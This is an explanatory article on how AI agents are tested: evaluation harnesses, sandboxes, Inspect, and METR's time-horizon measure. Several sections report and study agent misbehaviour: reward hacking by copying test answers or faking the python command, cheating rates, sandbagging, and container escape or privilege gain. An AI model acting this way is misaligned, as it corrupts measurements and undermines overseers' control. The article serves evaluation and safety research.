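# Evaluation Harnesses and Agent Sandboxes as Measuring Instruments for AI Safety Research

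## How an AI agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a command line. Researchers test an agent by giving it a task inside an isolated computer, letting it work, and scoring the result. Much of AI safety research relies on such tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has evaluated leading systems since November 2023, largely to find out whether they have dangerous capabilities in fields that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as critical to national security and public safety. Researchers developing an alignment method, a way of making a model behave as its developers intend, can train one version of a model with the method and one without, then compare them on the same tasks. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* lists such feedback on techniques as one reason evaluation matters. Decisions about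 deploying models also increasingly depend on evaluation scores, as Chen (2026) notes in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*.

If safety researchers cannot trust the tests their experiments depend on, poor measurement may hold alignment research back more than any shortage of ideas or computing power. Agent testing is a young practice, and its practitioners are cautious about it. AISI wrote, in a report on talks within an international network of government institutes, that there was not yet a settled best practice for evaluating whole AI systems, as opposed to models alone.

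### One task from start to score

Suppose an agent has to repair a small Python program that reads a hotel's list of bookings and prints how many nights each guest stayed. The program subtracts the arrival day of the month from the departure day, so it gives the wrong answer whenever a stay runs past the end of a month. A guest who arrives on 30 January and leaves on 2 February gets minus 28 nights. This invented example follows the layout of Terminal-Bench, a widely used collection of command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution.

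The instruction is a few lines of plain text: the program miscounts stays that cross a month end; fix it and keep the output format. The container image is a stored copy of a small Linux system that includes Python, the faulty program and a file of sample bookings. A settings file sets the limits. Harbor is the software that now runs these tasks, and its documentation page *Differences from Terminal-Bench* gives an example with one processor, two gigabytes of memory and 120 seconds of working time. The reference solution is a correct fix that the task's author wrote in advance and the agent never sees. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends one for every task because it proves that the task has a solution and that the tests accept it.

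An evaluation harness is the software that sets up tasks, runs agents on them, calls the grader and stores the records. Harbor and AISI's Inspect are two examples. For each run, the harness starts a fresh container from the image, so every run begins with the same files. The agent's commands run in this container, called the sandbox, and, if the isolation holds, nowhere else.

The agent works in a loop inside the sandbox. A separate piece of software, the scaffold, sends the model the instruction and a description of its tools. The model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it and sends back the output, and the model replies with the next command. Here the agent might list the files, open the program, run it on the sample bookings and get the minus 28. It then replaces the subtraction with proper date arithmetic, runs the program again and gets 3. Then the stopping rule ends the loop.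 Terminus 2, the reference scaffold released with Terminal-Bench, has the model state in its reply whether the task is complete. A limit on time or steps stops agents that never report the task complete.

The harness copies the tests into the sandbox only at this point, so that the agent cannot read them earlier. *MetaPI* (2026) gives this reason in its description of one implementation of Terminal-Bench. The tests run the repaired program on bookings that the agent never saw, perhaps one that spans New Year and one that spans 29 February. A script then writes 1 to a file if every answer is right and 0 if any is wrong. In this task the tests are the grader, the part that turns what the agent did into a score. Other evaluations use a person as the grader, or a second language model with a list of criteria.

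The harness stores the score and the trajectory, which is a step-by-step record of the commands, their output and any reasoning the model wrote down. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent can end a run by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. If the task is to repair a program, it makes sense to grade the program and ignore what the agent says about it, but what the agent says may matter a great deal to a researcher studying honesty.

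### Two things called a harness

The literature uses "harness" for both the evaluation harness and the scaffold, which do different jobs. *Harness Engineering* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to run it against tasks, from an agent harness, or scaffold, which wraps a model to make it act. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the confusion to the word's history. Software engineers had long used "test harness" for the scripts that run a program under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term for their test suites, and makers of coding agents then applied it to the product around the model. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, "harness" means the software that runs the test, while *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses it for the scaffold. A sentence like "we updated the harness" may therefore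 mean a change to the test software or to the agent being tested.

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model, because the scaffold determines what the model sees, what happens after a failed command and when the run stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), where "harness" again means the scaffold, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a later set of repair tasks, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15, while papers routinely present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and scaffold.

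### Why an agent test has more places to go wrong

A question-and-answer test compares one string with a reference, once, in one function. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, contrasts this with agent tests to explain why agent tests are more exposed to error. Grading code for a question-and-answer test rarely depends on anything the model did before it answered, while nearly all the grading in the bookings task depends on the model's earlier actions.

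The sandbox itself can affect an agent's results. If it has too little memory, a correct repair can crash, and it will crash for every agent in every run. Anthropic points out that such failures are not independent, so ten of them provide much less information than ten separate mistakes would. Leftovers from earlier runs can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts.

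A run can also break before the agent does anything. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark that runs on Harbor, had to install most scaffolds inside each task's container, and the installation failed on some images. Between 4.5% and 21.5% of attempts with these outside scaffolds ended in such an error, compared with 3.5% to 5.5% with Terminus 2, which needs no installation. If the benchmark had counted these errors as failed tasks, part of the gap would have looked like a difference in skill.

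The agent's own behaviour can even determine whether its work is graded. Liu explains that in many conversational tests, the grader runs when the episode ends, and the episode ends only when the agent calls a particular tool or a simulated customer sends a stop signal. If the bookings task had a similar rule, its tests might start only when the agent typed "submit". One scaffold might prompt its model to do this, while another lets the model finish with a closing message, leaving a correctly repaired program ungraded. Harnesses usually store a missing grade as a failure, so the second agent would get the same 0 as an agent that failed to repair the program. The Terminal-Bench implementation in *MetaPI* avoids part of this problem by recording a test run without a verdict as an evaluation error.

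Faults of this kind can last because few people test the grader. Chen argues that benchmark designers treat the grader as the definition of success, so an error in it goes unnoticed, since the grader is the tool that should have caught it.

### Capability and propensity

Researchers may want to know whether the agent in the hotel's sandbox can repair the program, which is a capability. They may also want to know what it tends to do when the repair turns out to be hard, which is a propensity. For instance, it might delete the awkward bookings from the sample file so that the output looks right.

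*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, in which a system's capabilities are the things it would reliably succeed at if it tried. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at AISI, defines propensity as "what models will try to do". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that propensity must be a tendency the agent shows under the conditions of its deployment.

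Capabilities and propensities require different experiments. To measure a capability, evaluators try to get the best performance out of the system. In some of its cyber tests, AISI switches off the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, because they would hide what the model can do. One genuine success is strong evidence of a capability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it is missing, since a better scaffold might have succeeded. To measure a propensity, evaluators need conditions close to ordinary use, including the filters, and they need to know how often the behaviour occurs, which a single alarming trajectory cannot show. AISI concedes that researchers in this line of work find worrying behaviour by searching for it, so its frequency elsewhere is unclear, and that an innocent explanation often fits too. For example, the agent that deleted the bookings may have mistaken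 them for typing errors.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that propensity evaluations based on past conditions also become outdated when an agent will meet other agents and situations that its operators cannot foresee, so evaluators have to assess capability instead. Perhaps partly for such reasons, capability tests are much more developed than propensity tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) finds that most measures of propensity are still simple averages of some bias or tendency. *PropensityBench* is an attempt to narrow the gap, with 5,874 scenarios that give a model simulated dangerous tools, for example in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and let it choose whether to use them.

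The separation between capability and propensity is imperfect because the definition of capability includes a condition about propensity, "if it tried". A model that holds back will score like a model that cannot do the task.

### Reward hacking

An agent can also score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader or the environment instead of doing the intended task. Suppose the bookings task's developer accidentally left the tests in the container image. According to Harbor, task developers sometimes did this under Terminal-Bench's older format. The agent finds the test file, copies the expected numbers into the program and scores 1 without fixing the date arithmetic.

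The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives numerical rewards during training, and it fits evaluations only loosely. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, follows the common usage in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) but points out that a model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation. METR interprets the cheating as a habit that the model learned in training and carries over to tests that resemble training. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), avoid the word "reward" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* and refer instead to cheating that undermines the validity of the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring.

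In CAISI's records, agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and in at least 4.8% of runs on an internal benchmark of software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. AISI reviews trajectories by hand before it publishes capability results and believes that those results include no successful cheats, but this depends on how reliably the review detects cheating.

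Hiding the tests from the agent seems to reduce reward hacking. METR found that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked more than 43 times as often on one task suite as on another, and suspected this was because the model could read the whole scoring function in the first suite. The suites also differed in difficulty and scaffold, so the comparison is only suggestive. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to provoke reward hacking in programming tasks, compared hidden tests with a language model judge as ways to detect it afterwards. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* also describes using language models to read stored trajectories, because there are far too many for people to read.

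A trajectory that contains reward hacking is useless for measuring capability, but it may be highly informative to a researcher studying propensity.

### Reliability, validity, saturation and reproducibility

Reliability is how little a score changes when researchers repeat a measurement, and validity is how well the score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. Validity is harder to establish because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes, researchers cannot measure a capability directly the way they measure height. They infer it from performance on tasks they hope depend on it.

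A test can be reliable but invalid. Suppose the instructions for the bookings task do not say where to put the repaired program, and the tests look for it in a folder that the agent has no reason to use. Every agent then fails every time, so the score is consistent but does not measure skill at program repair. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found this kind of fault, and the company considers a score of zero over many attempts by a leading model more likely to indicate a broken task than a weak agent. Faults in a benchmark can greatly lower scores. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and other tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold,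 the score was 95%. Because both changed, the figures do not show how much of the rise came from the grading alone.

The reverse also happens. Suppose the hidden tests are sound but give the program only one second to finish, on a machine shared with other runs. A correct repair then fails whenever the machine is busy. The average over many runs may still rank agents by skill, but a single run is nearly useless. Evaluators can use statistics to estimate how many runs they need.

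Validity also depends on coverage. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses "content validity" for whether a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing under study. One program about hotel nights, for example, does not represent software engineering. The gaps are more serious for safety. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis covered only public benchmarks, so private tests of these abilities may exist.

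A test is saturated when systems solve nearly every task, so it no longer separates them or sets an upper bound on what they can do. If every current agent repairs the hotel's program, that task doesn't help in choosing between two agents, even if it is reliable and valid. This is a problem when testing for a dangerous capability, because a full score shows only the minimum the system can do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against using a fixed score to identify saturation, since a test can stop separating systems well below 100%, for example if a third of the tasks are broken and every agent solves the rest. Saturated tests can still show when an agent gets worse, and Anthropic keeps running such tasks to catch new versions that have lost an old ability.

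A result is reproducible if other people can get it again from the stated conditions and records. For the bookings task, they would need the image, the instruction, the limits, the tests and the exact version of the scaffold, which is often difficult to obtain. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs all its models in one open scaffold because commercial ones change between releases, after which nobody can reproduce the old score. Graders also change. Liu argues that when maintainers revise a benchmark's grading code and apply it to old trajectories, they are making a new measurement, even though no agent has run again.

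A reproducible result can still be wrong. Any laboratory that downloads the bookings task with the misplaced folder will get the same zero. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) found a similar problem when language models were used to annotate institutions' public texts. Independent models agreed closely with one another, but their annotations had limited validity as a measure of what surveys of the same subject were meant to capture.

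## Inspect, a framework shared by governments and laboratories

Inspect is an evaluation harness that AISI built for its own tests and released as open-source software in May 2024. Other government institutes, safety organisations and independent researchers have since adopted it. AISI's programmers therefore affect these groups' measurements when they decide on a time limit or a container's internet access.

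### The bookings task in Inspect

An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer (Inspect's word for the grader), as UK AISI's *Inspect* explains. Each sample in the dataset contains an input for the model and usually a target, which is the right answer or some guidance for grading. The solver produces a result from the input and can be anything from a single call to the model to a complete agent scaffold.

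The task of repairing the hotel's bookings program might look like this in Python, without the import lines and the text of the tests:

```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy()])
def hidden_tests():
    async def score(state, target):
        await sandbox().write_file("/tmp/check.py", CHECKS)
        result = await sandbox().exec(["python", "/tmp/check.py"], timeout=60)
        return Score(value=CORRECT if result.success else INCORRECT)
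    return score

@task
def hotel_nights():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(input="nights.py miscounts stays that cross a "
                              "month end. Fix it; keep the output format.")],
        solver=react(tools=[bash(timeout=180)]),
        scorer=hidden_tests(),
        sandbox="docker",
        epochs=10,
        time_limit=30 * 60,
        token_limit=500_000,
    )
```

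A researcher starts the evaluation by typing `inspect eval` followed by the names of the file and a model. The `@task` line lets Inspect find the evaluation in the file. The dataset here has one sample, though a real benchmark would load many from a file. `react` is a built-in agent, which UK AISI describes as a loop of reasoning, acting and observing that continues until the model submits an answer. The agent gets one tool, a Linux command line called `bash`, and Inspect stops any command that runs longer than three minutes.

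The line `sandbox="docker"` tells Inspect to look in the task file's directory for a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building a container image. Inspect builds the image and starts a container from it. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, so with `epochs=10` the agent attempts the repair ten times, each in a new container, and Inspect averages the ten scores.

When the agent finishes, Inspect calls `hidden_tests`, which writes the test script into the container, runs it and returns a pass if the script ends without an error. The tests stay hidden until then, but they run in a container that the agent has just been using, often with administrator rights. Nothing in this code would prevent an agent from passing by replacing the `python` command with a program that always reports success.

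The last two lines stop a stuck agent by ending the run after 30 minutes or 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Inspect can also limit messages, calls to the model or cost in dollars. A run that reaches a limit still gets a score, but that score is expected to be "incorrect" nearly every time, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. The bookings task could be an exception, because its scorer tests the program in the container and needs no final message from the agent. An agent that fixed the date arithmetic in ten minutes and then rechecked it until time ran out would still pass.

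The token limit normally counts what the model reads as well as what it writes. The scaffold resends the earlier conversation at each step, so an agent that prints long files uses up its allowance much faster than one that prints short extracts. The time limit includes time Inspect spends waiting for a busy model provider. A separate setting, `working_limit`, subtracts most of that waiting, but with some providers Inspect cannot distinguish a slow answer from a series of failed attempts, so both count as work. Two models with the same limit may therefore get different amounts of useful time. AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability and how fast the leading systems appear to improve.

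Inspect also distinguishes a failed task from a technical failure in the run. If an agent's command takes too long or asks for a file the agent may not read, Inspect can pass the error to the model, which can then try something else. If the connection to the container fails, the model does not see the error, and Inspect marks the sample as an error instead of scoring it. Evaluators can have Inspect retry such samples, or stop the evaluation if, for example, more than 10% of all samples end in errors, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*.

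A developer writing a scorer can still get this distinction wrong. If the agent's repair contains an endless loop, the 60-second timeout in `hidden_tests` raises an error, and the code does not count this error as a failed repair. Inspect would record a broken run, although the agent made the mistake.

Inspect writes the results to a log file. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log records the task, the model, the solver's settings, token use, any errors, and each sample's input, output, score and trajectory. Inspect normally keeps the raw exchange with the model provider only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. If a researcher later finds a fault in the grader, they can correct the scores in the log. Inspect then recalculates the averages and records the original score, the new score, who made the change and why. This partly addresses Liu's concern about regrading, because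 a reader of the log can see that a second measurement has replaced the first.

### Choosing a sandbox

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands into it through a small set of functions, mainly for running commands, reading files and writing files. The `bash` tool uses these functions and contains nothing specific to Docker. A programmer can add another type of sandbox by writing new versions of the functions, along with code to start the environment and clean it up, following the interface in UK AISI's *Sandboxes*. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists sandboxes that outside groups have built this way, including one from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre.

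A researcher could move the bookings task from one computer to a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes by installing an extension and changing `"docker"` to `"k8s"`, since both accept the same Dockerfile. Proxmox runs virtual machines and does not accept Dockerfiles, so moving the task there would require the researcher to rebuild the environment.

The extra work provides stronger isolation. Containers on one computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so an escaping program would also have to break through the software that imitates the computer.

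AISI packaged its extensions for Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox as the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, with a protocol for choosing among them. The protocol, described in UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, covers tooling, host and network isolation separately. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host computer or damaging it. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can reach, including the internet. An evaluator has to decide on each type of isolation, because an agent in a very secure virtual machine can still do harm over an open internet connection.

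The agent needs a command line for the bookings task, so its tools can't be restricted much. An ordinary Docker container probably isolates the host well enough, since the task gives the agent no reason to attack anything. Network access can be turned off, which also stops the agent from looking up a published solution.

A cyber task might ask the agent to break into another machine and read a secret file. The agent needs attack tools and a target, so the evaluator sets up at least two containers on an internal network with no route outside. Kubernetes suits larger setups because it can simulate more complex environments and start and stop containers as demand changes. If the agent is very skilled, or the test is whether it can escape its sandbox, the evaluator would choose virtual machines under Proxmox. AISI leaves these decisions to the technical lead and the senior person responsible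 for each evaluation.

The network setting is easy to get wrong. If a researcher supplies only a Dockerfile, Inspect generates the rest of the configuration and cuts the container off from every network. If the researcher writes a configuration file, perhaps to add the machine under attack, that file completely replaces the generated one. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that Docker's default then applies, which allows outgoing connections to the internet. An evaluator who adds a second container and forgets the line that turns the network off therefore gives an attacking agent internet access. Turning the network off also restricts only programs inside the container, so a web search tool, which runs outside it, can still reach the internet.

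When AISI announced the toolkit, it was mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, though it was already testing deliberate escape. The documentation now also covers hostile models. It advises against relying on an account without administrator rights to contain a model, since a capable model may gain those rights inside its container. In October 2026, Inspect also began blocking Docker containers from writing to folders on the host computer, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026). An agent that can write to those folders could change the configuration file for later runs and give them more privileges than the evaluator intended, so a security failure in one run could also make later measurements unreliable.

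### From AISI's tool to common infrastructure

JJ Allaire, a software developer who had founded the data-analysis software company RStudio, wrote Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). AISI released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. Later in 2024, AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute started Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests to run in the framework.

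The library saves researchers from having to get unmaintained code from each benchmark's original authors working again, according to the maintainers' project page on Manifund, a funding platform. The page lists AISI, CAISI and METR among the users. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reported more than 70 evaluations eight months after the library's launch. By June 2026 there were more than 200, and over 240 people had contributed to Inspect itself, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR has built its own platform for running evaluations in the cloud on top of Inspect.

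Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework when it considered Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial, after which the organisation decided to retire its own software and build all new evaluations on Inspect. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests to the frameworks its partners used, and it thought it was better for everyone to work together to solve problems such as secure sandboxing once.

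Apollo also listed the drawbacks of switching. It would have less control over design, have to wait for other people to add features, and use a general library that was more complex than its own narrow one. It would also lose its own framework's stricter checks on data types. Moving the existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs. AISI now says that Apollo switched because of features that would have taken months to build, but Apollo's post refers to features that it expected Inspect to add. Apollo was partly relying on the development team, which had sometimes delivered a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it. Apollo got what it hoped for on sandboxes, at least, since it later adopted AISI's toolkit for them.

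Allaire is now a founder of Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops tools for reading and charting Inspect's logs. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, describes Meridian as the host of Inspect. However, UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, a package page from 2026, still directs developers to AISI's code repository and documentation, so Meridian seems to have taken on a share of the work more than ownership of the software. Version 0.3.287 came out on 31 October 2026.

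Inspect Evals has moved further from government, and Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) says the project accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that show it. This protects a small team from many poor contributions, but it also means that the maintainers' time limits how quickly faults are fixed.

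### What laboratories can hold fixed

The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint testing exercises on agents. Participants in such exercises want differences in their results to come from the agent, not from their own equipment, and a shared framework helps a great deal with this. Two institutes that exchange the hotel task's file and Dockerfile get the same instruction, scaffold, tools, limits and grader. Keeping the scaffold fixed is especially valuable because a different scaffold alone can change a model's score. Their logs also have the same format, so each institute can open the other's trajectories and check why a run failed.

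Some differences would remain. A Dockerfile typically starts from a public image such as `python:3.12-bookworm`, which the publisher can replace at any time without changing its name. Two institutes that build the hotel's container a month apart may get different software unless they specify the image by its digest, a code computed from its exact contents. One institute may have slower machines or run so many containers at once that commands time out. The institutes may also reach the same model through different providers, which affects how Inspect counts working time.

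Users may also have different versions of Inspect. AISI published eleven versions between 6 and 31 October 2026, and some of them changed the input models received. In version 0.3.278, for example, AISI corrected the order of text and images in prompts and warned that baseline scores might shift when researchers repeat a test.

Even if the institutes agreed perfectly, the task itself could still be flawed, as with the misplaced folder. Inspect Evals keeps a register where outside authors can list tests they maintain themselves. *About the Register* describes the quality checks on these submissions as "fairly minimal", to keep listing easy. Automated checks show which standards a test meets but do not block it from being listed. A listing is therefore good evidence that a test runs on Inspect, but weak evidence that it measures what its title describes.

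### The risk of depending on one framework

Laboratories that use the same framework are exposed to the same faults. In October 2026 alone, AISI fixed several faults in Inspect that could have changed results without causing a crash. Two standard scorers, `exact` and `f1`, gave a perfect score whenever the target became empty after Inspect tidied the text. When researchers ran several models or settings at once through the Hugging Face library, which runs models on a researcher's own machines, Inspect could generate every answer with the first request's model and settings. An experiment comparing a trained model with its untrained original might then have compared one model with itself. Another fault let a model's logged inputs and outputs change if the agent later edited a message, so the trajectory no longer matched what the model had seen.

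These faults may have affected few published results, since each needed particular conditions, but the changelog includes no estimate. A single error could still have wide effects, because Inspect now supports much more than capability tests. Redwood Research's Linux Arena, for instance, uses it for experiments on AI control, the study of safeguards that hold even if a model is working against its operators. A fault in Inspect's logging could distort both those experiments and a government's cyber tests.

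Default choices spread in the same way, and because they are not mistakes, nobody will fix them as bugs. If a command prints more than ten megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and report success. The limit is sensible because that much output usually means something has gone wrong. But a grader that reads its results from the output could lose the beginning without warning, and this could happen in every laboratory that kept the default.

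More people inspect shared code, which counters this worry. Only one organisation inspected Apollo's old framework, while Inspect has had hundreds of contributors. Its users also run it with many models, sandboxes and types of task, so they are likely to encounter faults that a small team would miss. AISI publishes each correction, so researchers who recorded the version they used for a result can check whether they need to repeat the work. Private frameworks are at least as likely to have bugs, and outsiders may never hear of them.

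This reply is convincing for faults that people notice, such as a container that fails to start, which will annoy dozens of users and probably get fixed within days. But many users can look at an undeserved perfect score without suspecting anything. Agreement between laboratories is also weaker evidence when they all use Inspect, because a fault in the framework would affect all their results.

Researchers can reduce this risk without giving up the common framework by repeating their most important results on a second one. The Inspect Harbor package makes this fairly easy for some agent benchmarks, since it lets Inspect run the same tasks that Harbor runs with its own software. If the scores differ, at least one framework needs checking. If they match, a fault in either framework becomes less likely, but a fault in the tasks or tests could still go undetected because both frameworks use the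 same ones.

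## METR's task suite and the time horizon

A score of 60% on a set of tasks means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are. METR, which now runs its tests on Inspect, measures difficulty by timing skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its chart soon became a standard reference in arguments about how fast AI is improving. Witkin notes in a critical essay, *Against the METR graph*, that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

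### From working time to a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, METR's collection of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take one minute to about 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. Repairing the hotel's bookings program would probably belong near the short end of HCAST, where one task, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes a person nine minutes.

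METR wrote such tasks in its own format, the METR Task Standard. In this format, a Python class defines a family of similar tasks. The class lists the variants, returns the instructions, prepares the container and scores the result. A bookings family might include variants for month ends, leap years and guests who cross time zones. An agent that solves one variant will often solve the others, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

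METR then measured how long people take to complete the tasks. It recruited testers who knew the field but had no inside knowledge of the task, and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On HCAST, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A task's length is the average time of its successful attempts, or an estimate if it had none.

Each agent attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

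p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task and t is the time the task takes a person. METR finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the difference in the brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast success declines as tasks get longer. The method adapts item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions from people's answers. METR instead uses human time as the measure of difficulty and predicts the agent's results from it.

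METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, by picking task families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It fits the curve to the new set and repeats the process many times. The confidence interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. If this interval is wide, the horizon depends heavily on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

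Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success. At 80%, it was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine the slope β in METR's formula, in which the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals β times the number of doublings between the task length t and the 50% horizon h. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.4 per doubling of task length.

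With this slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. So with a horizon of nearly five hours, the model should still fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones.

The shallow slope also makes the horizon sensitive to small errors in the success rate. Near the 50% point, the curve falls by about ten percentage points per doubling of task length, so a ten-point error roughly doubles or halves the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a steeper slope of about 0.6. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth as long as its 50% horizon.

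The confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). METR thought the upper figure was probably noise due to limited data. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and those tasks determine how far above five hours the horizon could plausibly be.

### A new suite and a new harness

In January 2026, METR replaced this suite, which it calls TH1, with a larger version, TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The tasks it removed or revised were mostly confusing, easy to reward hack or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. The upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest.

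The new suite changed METR's time horizon estimates for the same models. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to 320 minutes. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper. The doubling time for the trend since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and for the trend since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89 days.

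Forecasts based on the trend are sensitive to such changes. Opus 4.5's horizon is about five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. If the trend continued, the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days would bring the month-long horizon forward by nearly six months, even though no model had improved. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it considers the larger suite an improvement. It reports that most new horizons fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 shares most of its tasks with TH1.

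For TH1.1, METR also switched its evaluation harness from Vivaria, which it developed in-house in 2023, to Inspect. To measure the effect of the switch, it ran five models on the original tasks with both harnesses.

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria | 50% horizon with Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
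| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

Three horizons fell and two rose, so Inspect does not seem to shift all models in one direction. METR also compared each model's scores task by task, which is more sensitive because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. The large rise for Sonnet 4.5 was not significant. If that model's slope is close to 0.4, a change of about four percentage points in its success rate would produce the rise.

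METR suspects that GPT-4o and o3 were sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. These also differed between the two systems, so the experiment compares complete setups and cannot isolate the effect of the harness. On the new suite, the gaps nearly disappeared. o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, and the horizons of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each differed by one minute. This supports METR's conclusion that the revised tasks and random noise caused most of the changes in January.

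Two months later, METR changed its results again, without new runs. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, it corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures above predate this correction.

### When the tasks run out

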